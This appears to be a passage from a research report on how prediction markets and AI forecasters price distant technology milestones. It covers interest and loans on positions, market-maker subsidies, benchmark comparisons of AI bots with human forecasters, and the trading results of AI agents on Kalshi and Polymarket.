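A likelier reason is that nothing pushed the simulated prices up. If traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere, an event with a 5% chance of happening within two years can trade at up to 12 cents before anyone gains by correcting the price. But every agent had good evidence, and none bought Yes for fun or out of hope. Their instructions also gave the exact returns on their other investments, and they did all their trading at the start, with no news to react to. GPT-5.2 is a reasonable stand-in for a careful investor deciding whether to tie up money, but a poor one for the mix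 of enthusiasts and professionals who set the price of a Mars landing. The experiment is therefore better evidence that paying interest draws money into long contracts than that human traders' errors are small.

### Interest on positions

Kalshi now pays eligible American users with an average balance of at least $250 interest of 3.5% a year on cash and open positions, down from 4.05% when it announced the scheme. In the worked example, interest at 3.5% lowers the Yes price above which buying No is worthwhile from 21.8 cents to 10.8 cents. The largest error that can persist falls from 16.8 cents to 5.8 cents, but a milestone with a 5% chance could still look about twice as likely as it is.

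Polymarket pays a 4% reward, but only in markets it selects. An earlier version of its help page said the reward was meant "to keep long-term pricing accurate" and listed 13 eligible events. These covered elections, national leaders and a ceasefire in Ukraine, and none were about technology.

An exchange can pay interest at little cost, because it holds a dollar for every pair of Yes and No contracts and can invest that dollar and pass on the return. Polymarket, however, said that it funded the reward from its own treasury and might limit the total.

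Both exchanges calculate interest on a position's current value, which weakens the incentive for patient traders. In Maresca's example, someone who buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents spends $500 but earns interest on only $250 if the price drops to 25 cents. The incentive also depends on what she could earn elsewhere. Kalshi itself temporarily offers 7% on money backing positions in its perpetual futures, which are bets on the price of assets such as bitcoin or gold.

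Manifold tried paying 5% interest on play-money positions but soon stopped. Manifold's *New financial system* (2026) explains that users were creating fake markets to collect the interest, and that the same amount of new currency could be spent on more exciting ways to promote the site. Real-money exchanges choose their own questions, so they are less exposed to fake markets. They still have to stop traders from inflating a price just before the daily interest calculation, and Polymarket does this by checking positions at a random moment each hour.

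Commenters on *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* proposed backing contracts with shares in a stock-market fund, so that bettors don't give up stock-market returns. This would work for most subjects but could distort prices on technology. Suppose a milestone has a 5% chance of happening and would double the value of the fund. A contract that pays one share if the milestone happens would then pay a share worth twice as much, and traders who care only about average returns would price the contract at 9.5% of a share. A reader would have to know how the milestone affects the fund's value to work out the 5% probability from that price.

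### Loans against positions

A platform can also lend traders back the money they have staked. Manifold makes small free loans each day, worth 1–3% of a user's positions, and recovers them when the market settles. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* argues that the loans hardly help. Its example is a trader who values a payment 1% less for each day it is delayed, and who places a fair bet of 100 mana on a coin flip that settles in a week. The bet is worth −6.8 mana to her without a loan, −6.6 with a loan, and −0.07 if she earns interest of 1% a day.

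A week is too short to show the full benefit of loans, though. If a market lends a trader 1% of her remaining stake each day, she has 97% of her money back after a year. If she could borrow on those terms without any limit in the four-year example, she would buy No at any price above 6.5 cents, which is a better result than 4% interest achieves.

The limits on free loans undermine this. A user can't get more free loans once she owes as much as her positions are worth after subtracting her debts, and loans from any single market are capped at 5% of that net value. Once she reaches the total limit, any more money she puts into a long market is tied up again. In a comment on Manifold's announcement, one trader at the limit complained that he had to pass up a return of more than 5% on a three-year market. Another argued that a total limit without interest pushes people into short markets. Subscribers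 can borrow more at 0.03% a day, but that compounds to 11.6% a year, which is far too expensive for a bet that takes years to pay out.

Traders on the real-money exchanges have had to put up the full amount they could lose (Finance Magnates, *Kalshi Pushes Prediction Markets Into Derivatives Territory With Margin Plans*). In March 2026, a Kalshi affiliate obtained a licence for margin trading, in which customers put up only part of that amount. Kalshi still needed approval from the American regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (Bloomberg, *Kalshi Secures License to Offer Margin Trading to Pros*, 2026). A letter released in May by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) urged the commission to refuse. An outside firm, River Markets, already lends traders collateral for positions on both exchanges.

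Lenders protect themselves by selling a borrower's contracts when the price moves against her, but these sales create a new pricing error. Suppose a trader borrows to buy No on the milestone with a 5% chance when Yes costs 15 cents. Publicity then raises the price of Yes to 30 cents. Her lender sells her No contracts, which pushes the price of Yes even further above 5 cents, and she loses money even though her forecast was right.

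### Subsidized market makers

The standard subsidy pays traders for information but not for the time their money is tied up. Suppose Buterin's $50 subsidy funds a market maker that uses the logarithmic rule, and the 5% contract trades at 15 cents. A trader who moves the price down to 5 cents must stake about $79 and earns $3.65 on average after four years. The same stake in bonds would earn $17. A subsidy a hundred times larger multiplies all three figures by a hundred, so correcting the price would still earn less than bonds, however large the subsidy.

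The rule also makes the error cheap to create, since a stake of only 8 dollars can push the price from 5 cents to 15.

Polymarket subsidizes traders instead of a program. Its *Liquidity Rewards* describes daily payments to traders who keep buy and sell orders open near the current price. These payments compensate traders for waiting, but they reward orders near the current price whether or not that price is sensible. According to a commenter on *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?*, when the price is below 10% or above 90%, traders must post orders on both sides to qualify, which gives them a reason to bid on events they consider impossible. A leading Manifold trader who said he knew the largest buyers of Yes thought these rewards were part of their motive.

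Polymarket also lets users pay for extra rewards. The Defiant's *Polymarket Traders Vote on Jesus' Return* reports that trading on the Second Coming surged after one user accidentally contributed about $70,000. The extra trading presumably added no information.

### Date ladders and linked questions

Contracts on successive dates check each other, since a milestone can't be more likely to arrive by 2030 than by 2031. In the earlier example of two prices in the wrong order, a trader could buy No on the nearer date and Yes on the later one for a total of 95 cents and be sure of getting back at least a dollar. She gets the dollar by the nearer deadline, because by then either the milestone has arrived and Yes pays, or it hasn't and No pays. If that deadline is a year away, she earns 5.3%, barely more than bonds. If it is four years away, the prices must be out of order by more than 17.7 cents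 for the trade to beat bonds.

An exchange can remove this obstacle with software. Since the pair is certain to pay a dollar, the exchange could release the dollar as soon as a trader holds both contracts, and traders would then close even a one-cent gap. It could also sell the periods as outcomes of a single market whose prices always add up to a dollar. Either method makes the ladder consistent, but its prices could still be ten cents too high at every date.

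SciCast similarly reduced the capital traders needed for conditional bets. Laskey and colleagues describe a trader who makes one bet that counts only if some condition holds and another that counts only if it doesn't. Suppose, with $b=100$, she raises the chance of drone deliveries from 50% to 80% if regulators issue new rules, and lowers it from 50% to 20% if they don't. She could lose about 92 points on either bet. A simple program would set aside 183 points to cover both. SciCast's program set aside 92, half as much, because only one of the bets can count.

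Links between questions also let news, such as the result of a magnet test next year, move the market price for fusion power by 2040 without new bets on that question. But the links take work to build, and SciCast's users seldom bet on them. A link is also a distant forecast. A bet on the chance of fusion by 2040 given a successful test settles in 2040, or earlier if the test fails and cancels the bet, so an error in that conditional chance can last as long as an error in the 2040 price.

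### Short contracts on the steps along the way

Markets can also offer contracts on the steps toward a milestone instead of the milestone itself. A contract on next year's magnet test ties up money for months, and the band is only 2.4 cents wide when the wait is six months. Traders also build up a record sooner, which addresses the sceptics' complaint about feedback. But the operator has to write more contracts, rule on them and find traders for them.

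Prices for the individual steps aren't enough to give the probability of the final milestone. Suppose a fusion plant depends on three steps, and a contract on each trades at 70 cents. If the steps are independent, the chance that all three succeed is about 34%. It could be as high as 70% if they tend to succeed or fail together, or as low as 10% if failures rarely coincide. Only linked contracts or a forecaster's judgment can narrow that range.

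The list of steps may also turn out to be wrong. Before the 2025 Olympiad, a sensible set of contracts would have tracked the progress of Google's AlphaProof, but general language models reached gold-medal scores instead.

A contract can also settle soon if its payout depends on another market's price. For example, it might pay if the 2040 contract is above 30 cents next June. But this gives traders a reason to move the 2040 price. Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket* reports that the odds of Christ returning in 2026 rose because people were betting in a second market on whether those odds would pass 5%. The same could easily happen to a thinly traded technology contract, where a small purchase moves the price a lot.

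### What cheap AI traders can and can't fix

Buterin argues for AI traders because he expects them to study questions no person would bother with. They would reduce the effort of research, but the band formula doesn't include that effort. The 5% contract can stay at 15 cents even if research is free, because correcting the price takes 79 dollars that the AI's owner could put in bonds instead. The agents in Maresca's experiment received their evidence for free, and in the two-year markets without interest they still kept 83% of their wealth out of contracts.

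AI traders could even make long contracts less attractive. If they find hundreds of small errors in markets that settle next week, their owners will put money there first, just as Polymarket's traders kept cash free before the election. But AI traders can check prices at little cost, so they should help a good deal where prices are wrong only because nobody has looked, as with many contracts that settle within months.

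Buterin's supporters can reply that compensating traders for the wait would cost little. Paying the bond rate on the 79-dollar stake would cost a sponsor 17 dollars over four years and give the trader good reason to correct the price. For 200 such contracts, the interest would come to about 3,400 dollars, on top of the 10,000 at risk in the market makers. The reply is sound if the sponsor pays this interest as well as funding the market makers. But a market this small remains easy to manipulate. Anyone can still make the milestone look three times as likely with 8 dollars, and an AI trader has to commit ten times as much to undo it.

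Traders using play money don't have to weigh a distant contract against government bonds, since nobody can buy bonds with mana. But waiting still ties up their stake, as Manifold's traders found, because mana staked on 2040 can't also be staked on next month. An operator who runs AI traders could solve this by giving each agent a separate budget for every question, with no transfers between them. Betting on a distant date would then leave an agent with no less to bet on other questions. However, no agent's budget for 2040 would grow or shrink until the contract settled, so good traders wouldn't gain influence over bad ones in the meantime. The operator would have to decide which agents to trust from their results on questions that settle sooner.

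## AI forecasters compared with human crowds and experts

The forecasts AI systems make when they aren't trading are a starting point for deciding which AI traders to trust on a 2040 contract. On questions that settle within a few months, the best systems now forecast about as well as the best people. But few of those questions are about technology dates, and most settle too soon to test forecasts of dates years away.

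### How an AI system produces a forecast

Metaculus runs the simplest systems that forecast well, as a benchmark for other people's bots. A program searches for news about the question and pastes a summary into a prompt of about 30 lines. Following the prompt, a language model writes down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each outcome, then gives a probability. The program repeats this five times and submits a combined figure.

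Competitors add more stages. The bot that won Metaculus's tournament in the second quarter of 2025 wrote one report on how often similar events had happened and another on the details of the case, then collected five forecasts from three models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a system built by the company Cassi AI that splits a question into smaller ones, filters articles by relevance and date, and has several models forecast. Another model then reads their reasoning and sets the final probability.

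Runs of the same model give different answers by chance. If five runs give 55%, 60%, 70%, 75% and 90%, the median of 70% is usually a safer choice than a run picked at random, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Taking the median can't remove an error that all five runs share, such as one from an article used in every run.

Many systems finish by correcting for over- or underconfidence. The usual method, called Platt scaling, turns a forecast $p$ into a new forecast $p'$ by

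$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+b,$$

where the developer chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit questions that have already settled. Suppose events to which an AI gives 90% happen only 75% of the time. Setting $a=0.5$ and $b=0$ turns its 90% into 75% and its 70% into 60%. If the AI is too cautious instead, $a$ will be above 1. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested 12 models and found them typically overconfident, especially about events they considered likely. In two Metaculus seasons, a correction of this kind lowered the bots' average Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

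That gain may not carry over to technology. If a developer sets $a=1.5$ because an AI is too cautious about elections, the same correction lowers a 10% forecast for an early AI milestone to 3.6%. This makes the forecast worse if the AI already underestimates the pace of progress.

### Metaculus professionals against bots

Since the third quarter of 2024, Metaculus has asked the same questions of bots and of the Pros, a team of paid forecasters chosen for their track records. The bot team consists of the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros didn't answer, and the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had two hours for each question, while the Pros had two days and could read each other's forecasts and comments.

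On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is $100\ln(p_b/p_h)$, where $p_b$ and $p_h$ are the probabilities that the bots and the human Pros gave to what happened. If the Pros gave the outcome 70% and the bots 62.5%, the bots score −11.3, which was their average score in the first season.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
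| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The Pros won all four early seasons. The interval for the fourth quarter of 2024 includes zero, so that season alone doesn't show they were better, but the other three do. The bots' scores got worse in 2025 partly because Metaculus added numerical and multiple-choice questions, which they handled badly. On yes-or-no questions alone, they scored −14.8 in the second quarter. The field of bots was still improving, and one built on GPT-4o fell from 4th of 55 in the first season to 82nd of 96 in the fourth.

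The gap nearly closed in spring 2026. Metaculus reports that the Pros did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) shows an even smaller gap. However, Wilson's p-value of 0.935 implies the wide interval in the table, so the Pros could still be ahead by several points, or behind. About a hundred questions a season is too few to establish that the teams are equal.

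The bot team's result also depends on which bots are included. When Wilson combined all 274 summer bots instead of the best ten, they scored −12.1. A company that asks an ordinary chatbot for a date may therefore not get the accuracy of ten bots chosen for their records. Individual Pros still held the top four places in the summer ranking, down from the top nine in spring.

Metaculus also ranks models that use its own simple prompt, and people remain well ahead of them. In June 2026, Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* gave the Pros 36 points and Claude Opus 4.5, the best model listed, 19.5. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* puts the rate of improvement at 0.9 points a month. At that rate, models would close the gap about 18 months after Claude Opus 4.5's release in November 2025, which is how Metaculus could project parity for about June 2027. That projection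 applies only to models with the simple prompt. Teams of the best custom bots became statistically indistinguishable from the Pros more than a year before that date.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) counted five bots in the top ten of the summer contest on 20 August, including the leader. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts, and says such results are more like exhibition matches than strict comparisons.

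### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a larger test that gathers new questions automatically from nine sources. Half of the questions in each round come from markets and forecasting platforms, and half from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. The test compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

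According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 in October 2025, and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. The median public forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd over the previous year. AI scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, and the institute extended that trend to project that AI would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

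AI systems probably reached parity with superforecasters a few months early. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from the superforecasters. Cassi AI's system, which ranked first, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 41% of the time. Submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind were further behind the superforecasters, and their p-values of 0.14 to 0.16 are weaker support for parity.

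The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, so the institute has to compare them with AI systems on different questions, adjusting statistically for difficulty. It acknowledges that this comparison becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are normally part of the method. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. Metaculus's results partly counter it, because its Pros worked as a team on the same questions as the bots, and their lead also nearly disappeared.

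### Comparisons with market prices

ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price for any question that comes from a market, so a good score on these questions may mean only that a system copied the price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a forecaster would get by copying. ForecastBench converts a difficulty-adjusted Brier score $B$ to an index of $100(1-\sqrt{B})$, so a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores about 50.

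| Forecaster, on market questions | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The benchmark's basic models did barely better than a coin flip when they weren't shown the market price. When they were shown it, they would still have scored better by repeating it as their forecast. These models lack the search and other stages of a full forecasting system, so the result doesn't apply to Cassi AI's system. But about three quarters of all the entries on the leaderboard also scored no higher than copying the market price would have.

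Dominus then compared 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems, with the market price on the day their forecasts were due. This test is slightly harder because the price the forecasters had seen was ten days older. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest. Dominus argues that these two should be tested separately because other people had singled them out before the analysis. Tested that way, both narrowly beat the price.

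For technology dates, the result matters most on obscure questions that no human market covers, which is where Buterin hopes to use AI. An AI forecaster has no market price to copy on those questions, so ForecastBench's market scores are a poor guide to how well it would do.

The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) combines repeated searching, several forecasts and a final Platt correction. On 1,610 questions from a prediction market, it was less accurate than the market price, but a combination of its forecast and the price was more accurate than the price alone, so its forecast contained information that the price did not reflect. In a live test on 64 markets in August 2025, it had a Brier score of 0.100, but its developers concluded that 64 questions were too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's.

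*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) reports a much larger gap. Douven asked 15 language models about 208 settled questions from Manifold, without letting them search for news. Their average forecast had a Brier score of 0.266. Manifold's closing prices scored 0.098, but those prices reflect news from the last days before settlement. Douven therefore also used each market's price at the start of August 2025, when the newest models' training data ended. These prices scored 0.132, about half the models' figure.

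This comparison still favours the market, because 156 of the 208 questions had settled by August 2025 and their August prices are simply their closing prices. If closing prices were about equally accurate on old and new questions, the market scored about 0.23 on the 52 that were still open, little better than answering 50% every time. The comparison with OpenAI's models is fairer, because only 27 of the questions had settled when their training data ended in September 2024. The models scored between 0.33 and 0.35, and the market at that date scored 0.204. The market was clearly better, but the models also did worse than answering 50% every time, which shows how little a model can forecast from memory alone.

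An earlier study by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the median forecast of 12 models and that of 925 people on 31 questions. Douven explains that those people were volunteers who each gave one set of forecasts, while Manifold's traders choose questions they know about, react to each other and return when news arrives. A one-off poll is therefore easier to match than a market. The small number of questions also made it hard to detect a difference.

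### When the answer leaks into the test

Live tests are slow, so developers often use backtests, which test a new model on old questions. The claim that the AIA Forecaster matches superforecasters rests on a backtest. On two ForecastBench rounds that had already settled, it had a Brier score of 0.108, compared with 0.111 for the median superforecaster forecast. Backtest results can be misleading because the AI may have already seen the outcomes.

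Training data are one source of leaks. In Douven's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the correct outcome a probability above 50% for 70% of the questions that settled before its training data ended, but for only 44% of later ones. Leaks also exaggerated the advantage of large commercial models over small ones that run on a personal computer. The small models' average forecast had a Brier score 36% higher (worse) than the large ones' on the full set, but only 9% higher on questions that settled after every model's training data ended.

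Searches can leak the answer too, if a website has updated an old page or a search engine gives it the wrong date. The AIA Forecaster's developers found leaks in 1.65% of its search results, but a system may read dozens of results for each question. If leaks were spread evenly, a system that read 50 results would have a 56% chance of seeing at least one leak. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would make the share of affected forecasts smaller.

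Backtests of milestone questions are especially prone to leaking the outcome. Suppose a backtest set in January 2025 includes the question of whether an AI will win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad that year. An article on AI and mathematics revised since July 2025 is likely to mention the medal. A milestone that isn't reached usually produces no such announcement. A careless backtest could therefore make an AI look very good at predicting breakthroughs that come early.

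Lu checked whether news gathered after the fact leaked answers by comparing two sets of questions. For 334 questions, Lu gathered the news afterwards and filtered it by date. For another 130, Lu saved the articles on the day each question opened, before anyone could know the answer. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.135 on the first set and 0.138 on the second, so there is no sign that the later search helped it much. Other developers could run the same check before claiming that their systems forecast as well as people.

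### Models with an outdated picture of AI

A model's training data end months or years before people use the model. According to Douven, GPT-5.4's training data end around September 2024, but Douven's questions run to March 2026. Without looking anything up, such a model could report that an AI had reached silver-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2024, but not that AI won gold a year later.

Outdated knowledge makes an AI forecaster predict dates for AI milestones that are too late. Suppose the best score on a test rises by two points a month and the milestone is 60. The best score was 30 when the model's training data ended a year ago, so it is now 54 and will reach 60 in three months. A model that starts from 30 predicts 15 months. A news search fixes this if it finds the current score. It helps less when the pace has changed, because the model has to detect the change and give more weight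 to a few recent articles than to what it learned in training.

On Daily Oracle, a benchmark with questions written from each day's news, models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by about a fifth over four years as the questions moved further from the training data. Giving the models recent articles reduced the decline but didn't remove it.

Instructions can add to the problem. The Metaculus prompt includes the advice that good forecasters favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice for the average question, since 80% of the tournament's yes-or-no questions in the second quarter of 2025 settled as No. Following it is riskier in a field where the status quo changes every few months.

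One question in early 2025 was whether a Metaculus bot would reach the top 100 of a quarterly contest. The Pros saw that the bots ranked 277th and 299th and gave a probability of 0.7%. The bots did not find their own rank and gave 81%, assuming that AI was improving. A bot did reach the top 100, and the bots earned $100\ln(0.81/0.007)$, or about 475 points, which would raise their average by almost five points in a season of 100 questions. They were right partly because they missed the evidence that misled the Pros, so the result does little to show that they are skilled at forecasting AI.

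People have also underestimated AI, so old training data can't be the only cause of the underestimates. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution counts, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible score of 1.

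Forecasting errors aren't always in the same direction, as seen on Metaculus's short-term AI questions, so a developer can't correct AI forecasts just by making every date earlier.

### Technology questions and distant dates

None of the Metaculus or ForecastBench results above separates technology questions from the rest. Metaculus divides its scores by question type, and ForecastBench divides its scores between market questions and data series.

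Lu gives scores by subject for questions that settled after 38 days on average. All 12 models did worse on science and technology than on politics. The best model, o3, scored 0.149 on science and technology and 0.120 on politics. However, the models all answered the same questions, so their results are not independent, and some of the science and technology questions may have been harder.

Experts also found science and technology difficult. The Pros' median Brier score was 0.163 on these questions, compared with 0.0225 across all subjects, which means their typical forecast missed by 40 percentage points on technology and by 15 overall. The Pros had answered fewer than 20 of Lu's technology questions, so one or two surprising outcomes could account for much of the difference.

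Lu's scores don't show whether experts or o3 forecast better. Lu concludes that experts were far ahead because they scored 0.0225 and o3 scored 0.135, but the experts' figure is a median, which ignores their worst misses, and o3's is a mean. The experts' mean was 0.157, but the two means aren't directly comparable either, because the experts answered only 157 of the questions.

Scores for forecasts of distant dates are even scarcer. The Metaculus seasons last about four months. ForecastBench's 2024 round gave superforecasters 90 market questions, but only 57 had settled two years later, and those still open are the ones that would test longer forecasts.

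Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems how likely it is that Americans will get half as many colds and other respiratory infections by 2040. FutureSearch's system read 212 sources and gave 7%, which took five minutes and cost $8. Preseen's gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement shows that the systems can cheaply reproduce a skilled person's judgment, but all three forecasts could be wrong, and nobody can score them until 2040.

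A forecaster could estimate distant dates using conditional questions like SciCast's, which tie a distant milestone to a nearer one. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute thought the systems had improved since then but were still behind the best human forecasters.

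## AI agents trading in markets with humans

A forecast changes a market price only if somebody trades on it. Nearly all the evidence on trading by AI agents concerns whether they make money. For someone who wants to know when fusion power will arrive, it matters more whether the agents make prices more accurate.

Profit and accuracy are only loosely connected. A trader who buys contracts for less than they are worth and holds them until they settle makes money on average, and her purchases push the price towards the true probability. But traders can also profit without forecasting when, for example, a fusion plant will run. A market maker can offer to buy at 49 cents and sell at 51, an arbitrageur can buy Yes on one exchange and No on another when the pair costs less than a dollar, and a fast program can buy on a headline seconds before everyone else reacts. Schwarz says in The Transcript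 Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the AIs making money on Polymarket mostly use one of these three strategies.

AI traders that lose money might still help, by giving informed people someone to win from, as an automated market maker does.

### How an accurate forecaster loses money

Suppose a trader finds 100 contracts priced at 50 cents, each with a true chance of 60%. She gives all of them 60%, so she is perfectly calibrated and more accurate than the market. She bets half of her money on each contract in turn, and 60 of them pay out. Each win multiplies her money by 1.5 and each loss halves it. Ignoring fees, $10,000 becomes

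$$10{,}000\times1.5^{60}\times0.5^{40}\approx 334$$

dollars. If she had bet a fifth of her money each time, the same forecasts and outcomes would have left her with about $75,000.

Fees and the gap between bids and offers can also cancel out a small advantage. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) gives Kalshi's fee for an order that trades immediately as 7% of $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the price in dollars. Suppose the best bid is 49 cents, the best offer is 51, and a trader correctly puts the chance at 52%. If she buys immediately, she pays 51 cents plus a fee of 1.75 cents for a contract worth 52 cents on average, so she loses an average of 0.75 cents even though her forecast is better than the displayed 50%.

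### Tests of AI traders

Arora and Malpani replayed four sets of Kalshi markets from January 2026, on the price of bitcoin, the temperature in New York and American football. Their AI trader used GPT-4.1 nano, a small model that OpenAI released in April 2025. It started each replay with $1,000 and could trade every five minutes.

| Trader | Contracts traded | Profit or loss | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
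| GPT-4.1 nano | 2,077 | −$110.62 | −2.77% |
| Random trades | 83 | −$5.13 | −0.13% |
| Fixed trading rule | 714 | +$66.68 | +1.67% |

The fixed rule bought when a price fell far below its recent average and sold when it rose far above it. Almost all of its profit came from bitcoin. The AI lost far more in total than the random trader, but it traded 25 times as many contracts. It lost less per contract, about 5.3 cents compared with 6.2. Fees explain at most a third of the AI's loss, because Kalshi's fee never exceeds 1.75 cents a contract before rounding. The AI lost money mostly by repeatedly buying contracts for more than they turned out to be worth.

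Larger models also lost money when they traded with real money. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. All six were leading models at the time and are now about a year old. They lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. Overtrading can't fully explain the losses, because Grok 4.1 Fast made the fewest trades (129) and lost the most.

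Between January and April, five of these models, or close relatives, also made forecasts in Foresight Arena without trading. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compared about 350 forecasts from each model with Polymarket's prices, which had a Brier score of 0.1995.

| Model | Brier score in Foresight Arena | Return on Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.1945 | −25.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1954 | −20.5% |
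| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.1960 | −30.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.2010 | −30.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.2072 | −16.0% |

Of the five models, GLM-4.7 lost the least money on Kalshi but was the worst forecaster, so anyone who had used the Kalshi returns to choose a forecaster would have chosen the worst one. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best Brier score but lost a quarter of its stake. The two tests used different questions, and none of the models was significantly better than the market price, so the order of the first three is mostly due to chance.

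The same six models lost only 1.1% on average when they traded on Polymarket from 9 February to 9 March. They could choose from all of its markets, while on Kalshi they had a fixed list of 29 series. The smaller loss doesn't show better judgment, because they traded much less on Polymarket and one model didn't trade there at all. The percentage of winning bets is also a poor guide to judgment. An early version of Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled Polymarket bets and lost 1.85%, while GLM-4.7 won 10.5% and lost 0.09%.

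Zhang and colleagues valued open positions at the price the agents could have sold them for immediately. This is a sensible way to measure a trading account, but it would penalize a trader who was right about a distant date, because a correct bet on a 2028 milestone could easily have shown a loss on 9 March.

The most recent test, reported in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026), had four AI agents forecast all 104 football matches in June and July 2026 and place virtual bets of up to $100 at bookmakers' odds. The Brier scores below are the sum of the squared errors for a win, a draw and a loss, so a forecast that gave each outcome a one-third probability would score 0.667.

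| Forecaster | Brier score | Return on bets | Share of bets against the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting market | 0.4688 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | −18.1% | 58% |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 0.4706 | +10.3% | 5% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 0.4729 | +8.0% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | +3.7% | 14% |

None of the agents beat the market, but Claude trailed it by a negligible margin. The agents agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches, and their returns differed because they bet differently. Claude often bet on draws and underdogs when it estimated a higher probability than the odds implied, and it staked more when it was less confident. Grok nearly always bet on the favourite. Favourites won more often than their odds implied, so betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have returned 10%, about the same as Grok's bets.

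These returns also depended heavily on luck. Claude lost $275 in total, and one $40 bet at six to one would have erased that loss if it had won.

AI traders can also misread deadlines, a serious fault when pricing technology dates. In Free Systems' *Can AI Reason About Politics?*, a political scientist describes building an agent for Kalshi. The agent put a Republican victory in the 2026 congressional elections at 52.9%, against a market price of 20%, because it treated the elections as already over. Just before New Year 2026, it treated the deadline for Apple's chief executive to step down "before 2027" as days away, when it was a year away. Adding the current date to the prompt fixed most of these errors.

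The agent also recommended a bet that returned 60%, but its builder wrote that one trade "proves nothing". Few traders will ever see enough technology milestones settle to reliably detect a small advantage over the market price. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that if an AI's probabilities typically differ from the price by 15 points, it takes about 350 settled questions to reliably detect a Brier advantage of 0.02, and about 1,400 to detect one of 0.01.

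### What companies claim, and what profit shows

Companies that sell AI trading report much better results. In February 2026 Olas, a network for AI agents that also runs agents on a smaller market called Omen, launched Polystrat, which trades on Polymarket with its user's money. MEXC quotes the company as saying that over 37% of Polystrat agents were in profit, "versus less than half that number for human participants". Insight Ghana's *AI agents prediction markets revolutionize trading* puts the human figure at roughly 7–13%. Digital Today traces the story to a CoinDesk report of 15 March, when the agents had been trading for only about a month.

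Even if both figures are accurate, they don't show that the agents forecast better than people. Suppose 100 accounts each buy one contract at 90 cents, another 100 each buy one at 10 cents, and both prices are exactly right. About 90 accounts in the first group and 10 in the second will end in profit, although neither group has any skill and both break even overall. Account age also matters, since some people have been losing a little to the gap between bids and offers on Polymarket for years. Copies of one agent are likely to make similar bets, so a lucky month could put many of them in profit.

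The figure also means that up to 63% of the agents were not in profit. Olas rewards users in its own cryptocurrency for running agents, according to *Introducing Polystrat, an AI Agent That Trades Polymarket on Autopilot*, which may give them another reason to keep the agents running. The company also highlights a 376% return on a single trade, which is the return on any winning contract bought at 21 cents.

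A study by Roberto Gomez-Cram and three co-authors applied a stricter test to Polymarket's traders. LeCompte explains in *Wisdom of a Few?* that they compared the directions of each account's trades with random ones. An account would stand out only if it repeatedly chose the right side, rather than happening to buy a few winners. Of 1.72 million accounts that traded between 2023 and 2025, about 3.1% were skilled winners. About 44% of these still showed skill on trades outside the sample used to identify them, far more than luck would explain.

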